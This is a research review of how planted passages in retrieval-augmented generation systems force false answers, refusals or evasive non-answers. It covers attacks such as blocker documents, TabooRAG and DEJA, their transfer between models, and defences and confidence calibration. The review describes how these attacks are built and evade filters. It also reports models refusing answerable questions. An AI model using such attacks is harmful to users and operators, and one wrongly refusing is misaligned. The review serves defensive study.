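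In GRAB-RAG, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the answer rate with a false passage from 41.6% to 37.8%. All of that improvement came from Phi-4-mini, which went from 28% to 16%. The average for Llama and Qwen barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.6%. But on Natural Questions with supportive context, Phi-4-mini also abstained on 16% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It seems to have become more cautious in general without getting better at spotting false passages.

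One reason is that the model was prompted to reason about whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question, and more reasoning leads to the same conclusion because the passage does name a singer.

GRAB-RAG is a weak test of reasoning, though, because Setiawan's fixed template made every model first state whether it would answer, then give the answer, a confidence score and finally its reasoning. A fairer test would let the model work through the evidence before it decides.

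Muhamed and colleagues tested models with extended reasoning, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with a larger thinking budget, and found that it didn't improve refusal. This is better evidence than the GRAB-RAG result, but it concerns defects that a model can find by reading the context carefully. When a single passage is false, the context may contain no such defect, and the model would have to rely on something else, such as what it learned in training.

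### Checking the passage against memory

The last two GRAB-RAG policies use memory in this way. Both follow the same procedure up to the final comparison:

1. The model answers from the passages, with the instruction to abstain if they aren't enough. If it abstains, so does the system.
2. The model answers the same question without passages. If it abstains or reports confidence below 50 out of 100, the system releases the answer from step 1.
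3. Otherwise, the system compares the closed-book answer with the evidence and abstains if they conflict.

The first version checks whether the wording of the two answers overlaps heavily. The second uses a separate model trained to detect whether one text supports or contradicts another. This version abstains if any retrieved passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

These checks cut the answer rate with a false passage to 13.3% and 14.0%, but they also cut the answer rate on good evidence from 79.3% to 33.4% and 54.7%. Some of the lost answers were wrong, but the first check discarded about half of the correct answers and the second discarded nearly a third. The checks reduced forced answers but caused needless abstentions, even when no attacker was involved.

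The main cause was poor memory. The closed-book answer was correct for only 12% of the 532 questions used in the misleading condition. When the models did give a closed-book answer, they reported an average confidence of about 91 out of 100, so the cutoff of 50 removed almost none of these answers. A wrong answer recalled with high confidence could then override an accurate passage.

Setiawan confirmed this by giving the second check the correct answer from the dataset in place of Llama's closed-book answer. On Natural Questions with supportive context, the share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate with a false passage stayed about the same (7.4% before, 6.9% after). No real system has the correct answer available, so this only shows where the losses came from. With degraded context, the check still discarded 58.3% of the correct answers, possibly because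 the comparison model treated some unrelated passages as contradictions.

A memory check doesn't help if the model doesn't answer from memory. Phi-4-mini abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions in the closed-book setting, so the system usually released the answer drawn from the passages. The check can also make things worse when the model's memory contains the same mistake as the planted passage, because the two then appear to confirm each other. Setiawan treats both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend using them. Comparing several independently retrieved passages is a different approach, discussed later with the defences.

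### Telling the model to be sceptical

Telling a model to use only the retrieved passages can stop it from using what it already knows. *In RAG We Trust?* tested a model that always abstained when it had to answer from irrelevant passages, but got 83.7% of the same easy factual questions right with no passages. The instruction that makes a model abstain reliably when evidence is missing therefore also removes a possible defence against false evidence.

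*Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite instruction. Its "skeptical" prompt let the model label the context incorrect or misleading and choose an answer using its own judgment. The questions were multiple choice, with the correct answer, the attacker's answer and "I don't know" as options. The table gives results when the only passage was false. Its wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published accuracy measures.

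| Model and dataset | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | neutral | 33% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | sceptical | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HotpotQA | neutral | 23% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HotpotQA | sceptical | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | neutral | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | sceptical | 37% | 63% | 0% |

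The sceptical prompt almost eliminated abstention in both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but it helped GPT-4 a great deal and made GPT-3.5 worse. For Claude on HotpotQA, it tripled correct answers but also raised wrong answers from 13% to 19%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, the sceptical prompt lowers the average loss from 0.26 to 0.21. If the penalty for an abstention is 0.1, the neutral prompt does slightly better.

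The format also made scepticism easier than it would be in practice. There were only two substantive answers, so a model that distrusted the passage could pick the other one. A person who asks a chatbot an open question doesn't give it a short list of answers that includes the correct one. The results from Su and colleagues are useful evidence that prompts affect how much a model relies on memory, but they are weak evidence about open questions, and the models are now old.

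Diluting the false passage with more passages from the ordinary database barely helped. Adding passages written to support the correct answer did help, which suggests that extra text on the same subject must also support the correct answer to counter the false passage.

### Do larger models do better?

GRAB-RAG tested only small models, and the evidence on larger ones mostly measures whether they give the right answer, without separating abstentions from errors.

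Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, asked models whether various medical treatments work. With no documents, GPT-5 agreed with the medical consensus on 81.6% of 27 general health questions in their original wording. One helpful document raised agreement to 98.7%, while one document that a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong conclusion lowered it to 2.6%. GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 88.9% to 4.4% in the same test.

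These figures aren't rates of forced answers, because a response that took no position would presumably have counted as a failure too. A second model classified the position each response took, and only responses that matched the consensus counted as correct. Still, GPT-5 could answer most of the questions without help, so it clearly didn't use what it knew to correct the document.

The effect depended on the text and the subject. Harmful pages written by people left GPT-5 at 43.4%, far above its result with the purpose-written page. On 22 questions about COVID-19, the purpose-written documents lowered GPT-5 from 86.3% to 31.1%, a smaller drop than on general health. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more heavily against misinformation about COVID-19 than about lesser-known subjects such as using duct tape on warts. They also found that models did better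 when helpful documents appeared alongside the false ones.

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared five models on 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They converted each question into a short reference article and made versions of it that confidently stated the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, answered 78.6% of the questions correctly with no articles and about 75% when it retrieved the false versions. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to about 30% for Qwen3-32B, and from 77.1% to about 50% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

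A model that can answer a question correctly on its own may therefore still repeat the false answer in a retrieved article. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer despite the false article much more often than Qwen3-32B did. The comparison may favour Opus somewhat, since another Claude model wrote the false articles and might have left patterns that a related model can detect more easily. The questions also probably appeared in the models' training data, so a model's success on them doesn't show that it could reject a false claim about something absent from that data.

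The test by Yang and colleagues offered four answers and no option to abstain. A search of 2026 research found no study that gave frontier models a single false passage and an explicit option to abstain, then reported how often they abstained. GRAB-RAG's 41.6% may not apply to these models. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests that the best models could do much better on familiar facts, but on unfamiliar ones they, like any other reader, have only the passage to go on.

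### When the measurements are wrong

*In RAG We Trust?* is a corrected version of an earlier study by the same researcher and withdraws four of the original claims. The mistakes are easy to make in this kind of research, and two of them made an attack look less harmful than it was.

The study gives Llama 3.1 8B three passages and alters up to three of them by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation. It has only 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects, so the exact rates are uncertain. The corrected results are:

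| Passages altered | Fooled | Repeated a planted detail | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

A model counts as "fooled" on a question if it answered correctly from clean passages but not after the attack. This includes switching from a correct answer to "not enough information", so the 72% combines wrong answers and abstentions caused by the attack. The column for planted details is closer to what most people would mean by "fooled".

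The alterations were cruder than GRAB-RAG's, so the rise in abstention doesn't necessarily show better behaviour than GRAB-RAG found. Some produced claims such as "Madrid, Germany", which a model could reject without information about the Eiffel Tower's location. The rows also contain different mixes of questions, because the software could alter a passage only if it found a suitable name, number or verb. The model abstained on 31.3% of the cases in the first row, where nothing had been altered, but on 12.2% in a separate run that used clean passages for every question.

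The original study claimed that the model produced less unsupported text as the attack got stronger. It counted an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the retrieved passages, and counted every abstention as supported. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2%, largely because the model abstained more often.

For example, suppose a model abstains on 30 of 100 questions and gives 20 unsupported answers to the other 70. The metric, which is the share of all questions that get an unsupported answer, is 20%. Under attack, the model abstains on 60 questions and gives 12 unsupported answers to the other 40. The metric improves to 12%, although the share of unsupported answers among those given rises from 29% to 30%. If the model could have answered many of the additional questions it abstained on, the attack has made the system less useful even though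 the metric improved.

In the real data, the rate among actual answers fell from 33.1% to 25.4%, but not steadily. These figures are unreliable because the metric compared each answer with the altered passages, so an answer that copied the planted falsehood word for word would have scored as well supported. The corrected study uses a better test for planted details, comparing each answer with a record of what the software changed.

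The original study had no condition without an attack. Its software rounded the number of passages to alter up to at least one, so a setting of zero still altered a passage. Some answers in the supposedly clean condition placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The study attributed the resulting errors to random variation and strict scoring. The corrected version checks that the two prompts are identical when the setting is zero. The model still worded some answers differently on a second run, but it got 115 questions right in one run and 114 in the other.

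The original headline compared 77.9% accuracy on clean passages with 43.5% under the strongest attack. Those figures came from separate arms of the experiment, so part of the 34-point gap did not come from increasing the attack. Within the attacked arm, accuracy fell about 26 points, from 69.4% to 43.5%. Because of the rounding mistake, even the 69.4% result included one altered passage.

The differences in the fooled rate between swapping names, changing numbers and inserting negations were too uncertain to support any ranking after a correction for how much text each method altered. The original study had found that swapping names did the most damage and inserting negations the least, but the methods hadn't altered equal amounts of text. When asked to change all three passages, the number-changing method did so only 6% of the time, because most passages had no suitable number. The model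 repeated swapped names and changed numbers more often (15.2% each) than inserted negations (1.1%), but the automatic check was poor at recognising repeated negations.

The corrected study also weakens a fifth claim, that a rise in abstention could serve as a simple warning of an attack. Irrelevant passages would trigger the same warning, and an abstention doesn't show that the model rejected the false text. Of the responses that repeated a planted detail, 57.6% also said that there wasn't enough information to answer. An automatic count would record those as abstentions, but the user would still have read the false claim.

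## Can an attacker make a model refuse a question it could answer?

A single planted passage can make a model refuse a question it could answer. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted one document per question in databases of 2.6 million Wikipedia texts and 8.8 million web pages, and tested RAG systems built on six open models. Depending on the model and set-up, the systems stopped answering 28–73% of the questions they had answered before. The researchers call this attack "jamming" and the planted passage a "blocker document".

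The blocker displaced one of five honest passages in the context, leaving the other four. The loss of that passage explains little of the effect. When the researchers retrieved four honest passages and no blocker, the three models they checked lost at most 10% of their answers.

The attacker in this experiment can add and edit one document, send questions to the system and read the responses, but doesn't know which model or retriever it uses. The attacker's document, called a blocker, opens with the target question, so the retriever returned it for that question more than 97% of the time and never for any other question in the test. An automated search then adjusts the rest of the text until the system stops answering. The resulting text mostly reads as gibberish. A direct instruction to refuse often worked even better on these models, but it fails against any model that ignores instructions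 in retrieved text.

Shafran and colleagues counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not after, whether or not the first answer was right. The figures therefore don't show how often the attack suppressed a correct answer.

### Three excuses for not answering

The target of the search was one of three refusals that language models commonly give: that the context doesn't contain enough information, that an answer might encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. The three targets worked about equally well, with average jamming rates across the published results of 50% for missing information, 51% for safety and 48% for accuracy.

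These rates don't measure how often users saw each excuse. The search stopped as soon as "I don't know" appeared in a response, even when the target was a safety refusal, and the models worded their refusals in many different ways.

The results depended more on the model than on which refusal the attacker was trying to produce. The table covers twelve set-ups per model, combining two datasets, two retrievers and three target refusals. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

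| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 72% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 73% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51% | 60% | 55% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41% | 54% | 46% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31% | 50% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 45% | 36% |

A blocker made for one model rarely worked on another. The success rate was at most 19% between these six models, and at most 13% on larger or commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker therefore had to test the blocker many times on the system they wanted to jam, which an alert operator might notice.

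### Why a refusal is harder to notice than a false answer

A refusal caused by an attacker is harder to notice than a false answer because it contains no claim to check, and language models often decline questions even without an attacker. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, the Llama 3.1 system failed to answer 30–51 of every 100 questions before they had planted anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered a filter for sexual content.

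A developer who monitors the overall abstention rate is unlikely to notice one more unanswered question. Users will probably assume that the database doesn't cover the topic. To find the cause, somebody would have to suspect a particular passage, remove it and ask the question again.

### Are models with better safety scores easier to jam?

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker might exploit that tendency. Shafran and colleagues compared their jamming results with scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that tests models on properties such as avoiding toxic text, protecting private data and resisting small changes to the input. Llama-2-7B had the best overall and toxicity scores but was the easiest to jam. Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B had similar toxicity scores and similar resistance to jamming.

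The comparison covers only these three models, so two unrelated rankings would still put the same model first a third of the time. The Mistral model on the leaderboard was also a fine-tuned variant of the one in the experiments. Other safety benchmarks gave mixed results, and one ranked Llama-2-7B below models that were harder to jam. The finding suggested a connection between safety training and forced abstention, which a later attack tested more directly.

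### Making a harmless question look dangerous

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabooRAG, an attack that triggers a model's safety refusals. The attacker plants a passage of ordinary prose about the subject of the question, with no gibberish or instructions to the model. The passage presents answering as physically dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted. For a question about which tea brands are safe, for instance, it presented naming any brand as a public-health risk.

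Most of the questions had no such connection to danger. GPT-5.2 classed 508 of the 600 as far from any risky topic.

A language model writes the passage, and the attacker tests it on their own substitute RAG system, so they never have to query the target. This takes about nine model calls per question, compared with nearly 4,000 for a blocker document.

Li and colleagues tested nine models on 200 questions from each of the datasets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO (a collection of real web searches). They told each model to answer from the context and to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find an answer. As in the earlier study, they left out questions the model didn't answer before the attack. People checked 17,300 of the automatic judgments and found error rates below 1%.

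In each cell, the first figure is the success rate without a filter. The second is the rate with Prompt-Guard, a small Meta classifier that detects injected instructions, screening new documents before they enter the database.

| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% / 60.5% | 53.0% / 52.9% | 61.3% / 60.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6% / 66.1% | 50.3% / 49.7% | 62.4% / 50.5% |
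| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8% / 62.0% | 53.3% / 52.6% | 68.3% / 63.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% / 62.3% | 46.0% / 45.2% | 64.5% / 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% / 62.8% | 56.4% / 55.7% | 80.0% / 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% / 67.0% | 65.5% / 64.1% | 77.6% / 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% / 80.7% | 65.0% / 63.8% | 86.3% / 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% / 60.0% | 59.6% / 58.9% | 61.1% / 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% / 73.1% | 68.5% / 67.8% | 94.5% / 76.0% |

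The filter lowered the average success rate only from 66.2% to 62.1%. It worked much better against attacks that contain orders or gibberish. The success rate of blocker documents fell from 30.4% to 7.2%. An attack that adds an explicit order to a safety warning succeeded on 82–99% of HotpotQA questions without the filter, but on at most 7% with it.

The two models with the highest rates were both used to build the attack. GPT-5.2 wrote the planted passages, and Li and colleagues tried them out on DeepSeek-V3.2 as a substitute model. Without those two, the average success rate is 62.7% before filtering and 59.1% after. When Qwen3-32B wrote the passages instead, success on GPT-5.2 fell to 60.2% on Natural Questions, 56.2% on MS MARCO and 69.2% on HotpotQA. GPT-5.2 may be especially easily influenced by text in its own style, so its 94.5% is a poor guide to what an outside attacker would achieve.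 Even the lower rates would make a system unreliable on any question an attacker wanted to block.

Most of the attack's remaining failures on GPT-5.2 occurred because the planted passage was not retrieved. On MS MARCO, the passage reached the top five for only 70.6% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 68.5%. Once the passage was in the context, GPT-5.2 declined to answer 93–97% of the time across the three datasets.

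### Why the attack transfers between models

TabooRAG's passages work on models that weren't used to develop them. Li and colleagues used each of the nine models in turn as the substitute and tested the resulting passages on the other eight. Success rates ranged from 42% to 85%, compared with at most 19% for blocker documents. Passages developed on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the questions.

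Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar things, so a passage that triggers a refusal in one model will probably trigger one in another. In support, they show that the same passages tended to succeed or fail across all nine models. To predict which questions the attack would block on a given model, they ranked the questions by how often it worked on models from other developers. For a random pair of one blocked and one unblocked question, the ranking put the blocked one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

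Either shared refusal rules or differences between the questions would produce this pattern. If the honest passages for one question are weak, or the planted passage is unusually convincing, every model is more likely to decline. Li and colleagues checked that word choice alone couldn't account for the overlap, but they didn't control for the strength of the evidence. Their other experiments give better evidence on whether safety training is responsible.

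### What "I don't know" meant

Many models responded to the attack with "I don't know", which a user would take to mean that the evidence was missing. For 212 of these replies, Li and colleagues reran the question with the same passages, removing only the instruction to say "I don't know" when the context contained no answer. The model refused explicitly in 206 cases (97.2%).

They conclude that most of the original replies were safety refusals in wording that the prompt had supplied. The test shows that the wording came from the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the model was refusing for safety reasons, because a model that lacked information could also decline explicitly once it had no set phrase to use.

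In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added every passage that the dataset lists as containing the answer, so the model no longer lacked evidence. On Natural Questions, the attack's average success rate across the nine models fell only from 68% to 63%, and GPT-5.2 still declined 77.8% of questions. They ran the same test on an older attack that they adapted to cause refusals. This attack plants five passages, which can fill the whole context. Its success rate fell from 34–51% to 4–12%, so it had worked mainly by keeping passages with the answer out of the context.

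Li and colleagues compared five open models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusal. TabooRAG passages shifted the models towards this pattern more consistently than blocker documents or injected orders did, even though the user's question was harmless.

Together, these results make a good case that the attack exploits safety training, but prompting a model to be more cautious doesn't always make the attack more effective. When Li and colleagues switched to a prompt that put more emphasis on security, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 61.6% to 81.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 64.4% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But it fell by five to thirteen percentage points for the three Qwen models and by eight for Ministral.

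The distinction also affects what a developer should do when a system often says "I don't know" about a topic. Adding better documents may not help in this case, because the model can refuse to answer even when those documents are already in the context.

### Long replies that don't answer the question

An attacker can also make a model's answer useless without causing a refusal. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues call this a "soft failure" in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026). Their attack, DEJA, plants one passage that makes a settled question look disputed, subjective or too complicated to answer. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", a model under attack discusses the song but never commits to an answer, citing conflicts between sources that the attacker invented.

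To measure this, a language model scored each response for usefulness from 1 to 5. Scores below 2 count as explicit refusals, and scores from 2.0 to 3.5 count as soft failures, which stay on topic but avoid the key facts. The experiment included only questions whose responses scored at least 4 before the attack. The attack added the planted passage to the usual five, so it didn't displace any honest evidence.

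| Model | Dataset | Soft failures | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 92.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | HotpotQA | 79.9% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 81.8% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 82.1% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 83.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Natural Questions | 52.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 41.3% | 8.7% |

Counting refusals for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions would give an answer rate of about 99%, even though more than nine in ten responses were of little use. A standard refusal classifier also found almost no refusals. Many of these responses would count as abstentions under the broad definition in *AbstentionBench* because they express high uncertainty. The measured abstention rate for the same responses could therefore be close to 0% or above 90%, depending on the definition.

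The scores depend on judging whether a response is useful, which is less clear-cut than judging whether a model refused. Four graduate students rated 50 responses from each dataset and found soft-failure rates within about 2.5 points of the automatic ones. Neither measure accounts for whether the hedging was reasonable. A careful reader who found one source that contradicted the others might hedge too, but would still report what the others had concluded.

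Passages that DEJA developed on Llama-2-7B also worked against commercial models, causing soft failures in 67% of GPT-4.1 mini's responses, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 47% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. These commercial models are older and smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the weaker results on Qwen3-4B suggest that the effect varies a lot with training.

### Which defences helped?

The three research teams tried several of the same defences. The table shows attack success before and after each one, rounded to whole numbers.

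| Defence | Blocker documents | TabooRAG | DEJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag unnatural text | Catches most | Little use | Little use |
| Reword the question before searching | 32–72% → 2–16% | Natural Questions 76% → 74%; MS MARCO 69% → 44%; HotpotQA 95% → 95% | Natural Questions 97% → 91%; HotpotQA 85% → 84% |
| Retrieve more passages | Llama-2-7B 60% → 51%; Vicuna-7B 72% → 26% | Success rises | Llama-2-7B 97% → 99% |
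| Screen uploads for injected orders | 30% → 7% | 66% → 62% | No published result |

The first defence uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Blocker documents averaged 291, compared with 16 for honest passages, so a simple cut-off catches most of them. But TabooRAG and DEJA passages are fluent prose. On a set of financial questions, DEJA's passages had lower perplexity than the honest ones, so a perplexity filter would have removed honest passages first.

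Rewording the question made blockers less effective, although the retriever still returned them for most rewordings. With no attacker present, rewording caused 5–14% of questions to go from answered to unanswered and 6–10% to go the other way, depending on the model. Against TabooRAG, rewording helped only on MS MARCO.

Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text gave mixed results. Shafran and colleagues tested two such methods on 20 questions. StruQ, which trains the model only towards desired responses, made blockers more successful in eight of nine set-ups. SecAlign, which also trains the model away from unwanted responses, cut the success rate of blockers from 25–60% to 5–20%. Neither method targets passages like TabooRAG's, which contain no instructions.

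Li and colleagues also tried defences that assess a passage's content. The most effective was a classifier trained to recognise fake news, which reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 53.7% on Natural Questions and from 94.5% to 76.9% on HotpotQA, but made almost no difference on MS MARCO. Removing passages that seemed irrelevant to the question lowered the HotpotQA rate to 78.5% and had little effect on the other datasets. Asking a second model whether the context justified each refusal lowered the rate by less than three percentage points on every dataset, because the planted passage makes the refusal look justified. Filters that screen all the retrieved passages can help the attacker by discarding genuine evidence and keeping the planted passage.

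The largest improvement came when Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark compares poisoning attacks, added more texts containing the correct answers to the Natural Questions database. The attacks' success rate fell from 59% to 1% for blocker documents and from 85% to 3% for injected orders to refuse. The planted texts rarely reached the top results in the expanded database, so the extra documents seem to work by outranking them, not by changing how the model responds to them. This may explain why correct evidence barely helped against TabooRAG, where Li and colleagues added it to a context that already contained the planted passage. The benchmark didn't include TabooRAG, and a developer can only use this defence on topics that many honest sources cover.

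## Do confidence scores stay calibrated when the context is adversarial?

A confidence threshold reduces wrong answers only if they tend to score lower than right ones. Planted passages can weaken that tendency or reverse it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, gave Llama-3.1-8B five passages per question and replaced two of them with false ones. With the false passages included, the model assigned higher average probabilities to the words of its answers than it did with the original five, and its answers varied less across ten attempts.

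Confidence scores can lose calibration when the context is adversarial because the passages are already in the prompt when the system computes the score. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes P(a | q), the probability that a model gives answer a from question q alone, from P(a | q, c), the probability once the prompt includes context c. The usual confidence signals mostly reflect P(a | q, c), which can be close to 1 for a false answer if c states that answer clearly.

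### What each signal measures

Token probability is the most direct signal. A language model writes text in tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability. The probability of a whole answer r, given a prompt x that includes the passages, is the product

P(r | x) = P(r₁ | x) · P(r₂ | r₁, x) · … · P(r_N | r₁ … r_(N−1), x)

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower confidence scores. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35, so many systems use the geometric mean, which is 0.9 for both. A name that appears in a passage is easy to predict, so "Anne Archer" can score highly as the answer to who sang a song, whether or not she sang it.

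Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is of its answer. It is available even from commercial models that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates this number from the same prompt as the answer, so a persuasive passage in that prompt can affect both.

Agreement is the share of repeated samples that match the most common answer. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the samples are once they are grouped by meaning, so "Tami Lynn" and "it was Tami Lynn" count as one answer. In its simplest form it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. Suppose that, without passages, ten samples name Tami Lynn six times, a second singer three times and a third once. Agreement is 0.6 and semantic entropy is 0.90. If a planted passage leads all ten samples to name Anne Archer, agreement rises to 1 and entropy falls to 0, its lowest possible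 value. Every sample comes from the same passages, so ten matching answers may rest on a single false sentence. Even without an attacker, semantic entropy can overstate confidence, because McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the standard estimate tends to be below the true value.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is true from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe could therefore reveal knowledge that the model doesn't express. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that the activation pattern that predicts accuracy is almost unrelated to the one behind stated confidence. It also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion changed how another model internally represented whether a claim was true, so a planted passage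 might do the same.

Probes can also learn to detect something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer if the truth always determines that answer in its training examples, and that ordinary validation won't reveal the problem. A probe trained only on honest passages has a similar weakness, because "true" and "supported by the passage" nearly always coincide there. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case where probes tracked the model's instructed output instead of the truth. Probes also transfer poorly between different kinds of task. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) explains this by showing that the relevant directions in the activations are nearly at right angles to each other.

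### Why adding almost any passage lowers uncertainty

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a system adds context. They tested seven scores based on token probability, semantic entropy and similarity between samples, using 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B.

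The table shows the average semantic entropy for Llama on the PopQA dataset. (This version also uses token probabilities, so its values aren't comparable with the example above.)

| Model's answer after adding context | Relation of context to answer | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Supports it | fall | 3.8 → 3.2 |
| Same | Contradicts it | rise | 4.2 → 3.5 |
| Different | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | fall | 4.9 → 3.0 |
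| Different | Contradicts the new answer, supports the old | rise | 4.2 → 3.6 |
| Same | Unrelated | stay about the same | 3.9 → 4.3 |

The scores passed the two tests that require uncertainty to fall, but so would any score that falls whenever a retriever supplies passages. They mostly failed the two that require it to rise. In this test, Soudani and colleagues used an answer key to decide whether the context supported an answer. The drop in uncertainty from 4.2 to 3.6 therefore covers questions that the model got right from memory and wrong after retrieval. An attacker wants to cause this same change from right to wrong, although nobody had planted anything here.

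Even irrelevant passages lowered average uncertainty across all questions. One uncertainty score roughly counts the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral on PopQA, it fell from 4.18 without a passage to 1.08 with an irrelevant one, the same as with a passage that contained the answer.

The axioms assume that the context is true, so satisfying them could make an attack more effective. Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by

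1.20 − 0.05·E − 0.05·R₁ − 0.90·R₂

E measures whether the model's answer without the context (the old answer) matches its answer with the context (the new answer). R₁ measures how well the context supports the old answer, and R₂ how well it supports the new one. All three range from 0 to 1. If a planted passage contradicts the old answer and fully supports a false new one, the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.30. If the model keeps its correct answer despite the passage, the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 1.15, which makes abstention more likely. With ordinary retrieval, the correction did help the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

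### Calibration error and ranking error

Calibration and ranking are different properties, so researchers measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE) and ranking with AUROC. To compute ECE, they group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

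Suppose a system drafts eight answers. Six are true, and two repeat planted claims.

| Answers | Original scores | After subtracting 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two planted | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Six true | 0.96, 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.75, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73, 0.72 |

The original scores average 0.95, but only 75% of the answers are correct. With all eight answers in one bin, the calibration error is 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from every score reduces the error to zero, but AUROC stays at 0 because both planted answers still score higher than every correct one.

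With a threshold of 0.80, the original system releases all eight answers, two of them false. The recalibrated system releases none, so it withholds six true answers to avoid releasing two false ones. Lowering its threshold to 0.76 releases three answers, two of them false. No threshold can release a true answer without also releasing both planted false answers, and no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores will change that. Conformal methods choose their thresholds from scores like these, so they have the same problem.

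*NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on four datasets, with three retrieved passages per question, and found that their stated confidence was poorly calibrated and only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. Average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and retriever, and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68. In a controlled test of two of the models, adding two false passages to one correct passage raised ECE by 32% and 35% and lowered AUROC by 9% and 16%, but average confidence barely changed. Adding two irrelevant passages instead made the models more confident.

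Liu and colleagues then trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before answering and to answer from memory when the passages conflicted. This improved ECE by 10.9% on the training dataset's test questions and by 8.0% on other datasets. But every false passage in the training data appeared alongside a correct one. A planted passage with no correct passage beside it creates no visible conflict, so this training gives the model little basis for discounting it.

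### Better calibration doesn't mean better refusals

A system can also abstain because the model itself declines to answer, whatever the confidence score. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared this with abstention based on confidence scores in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (AAAI 2026). They sampled 16 answers per question from models with about seven or eight billion parameters and varied the mix of supporting and irrelevant passages, none of which came from an attacker.

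Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B never declined questions it could answer. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 35.5% of them. Replacing one of the ten with a supporting passage brought the rate back to zero.

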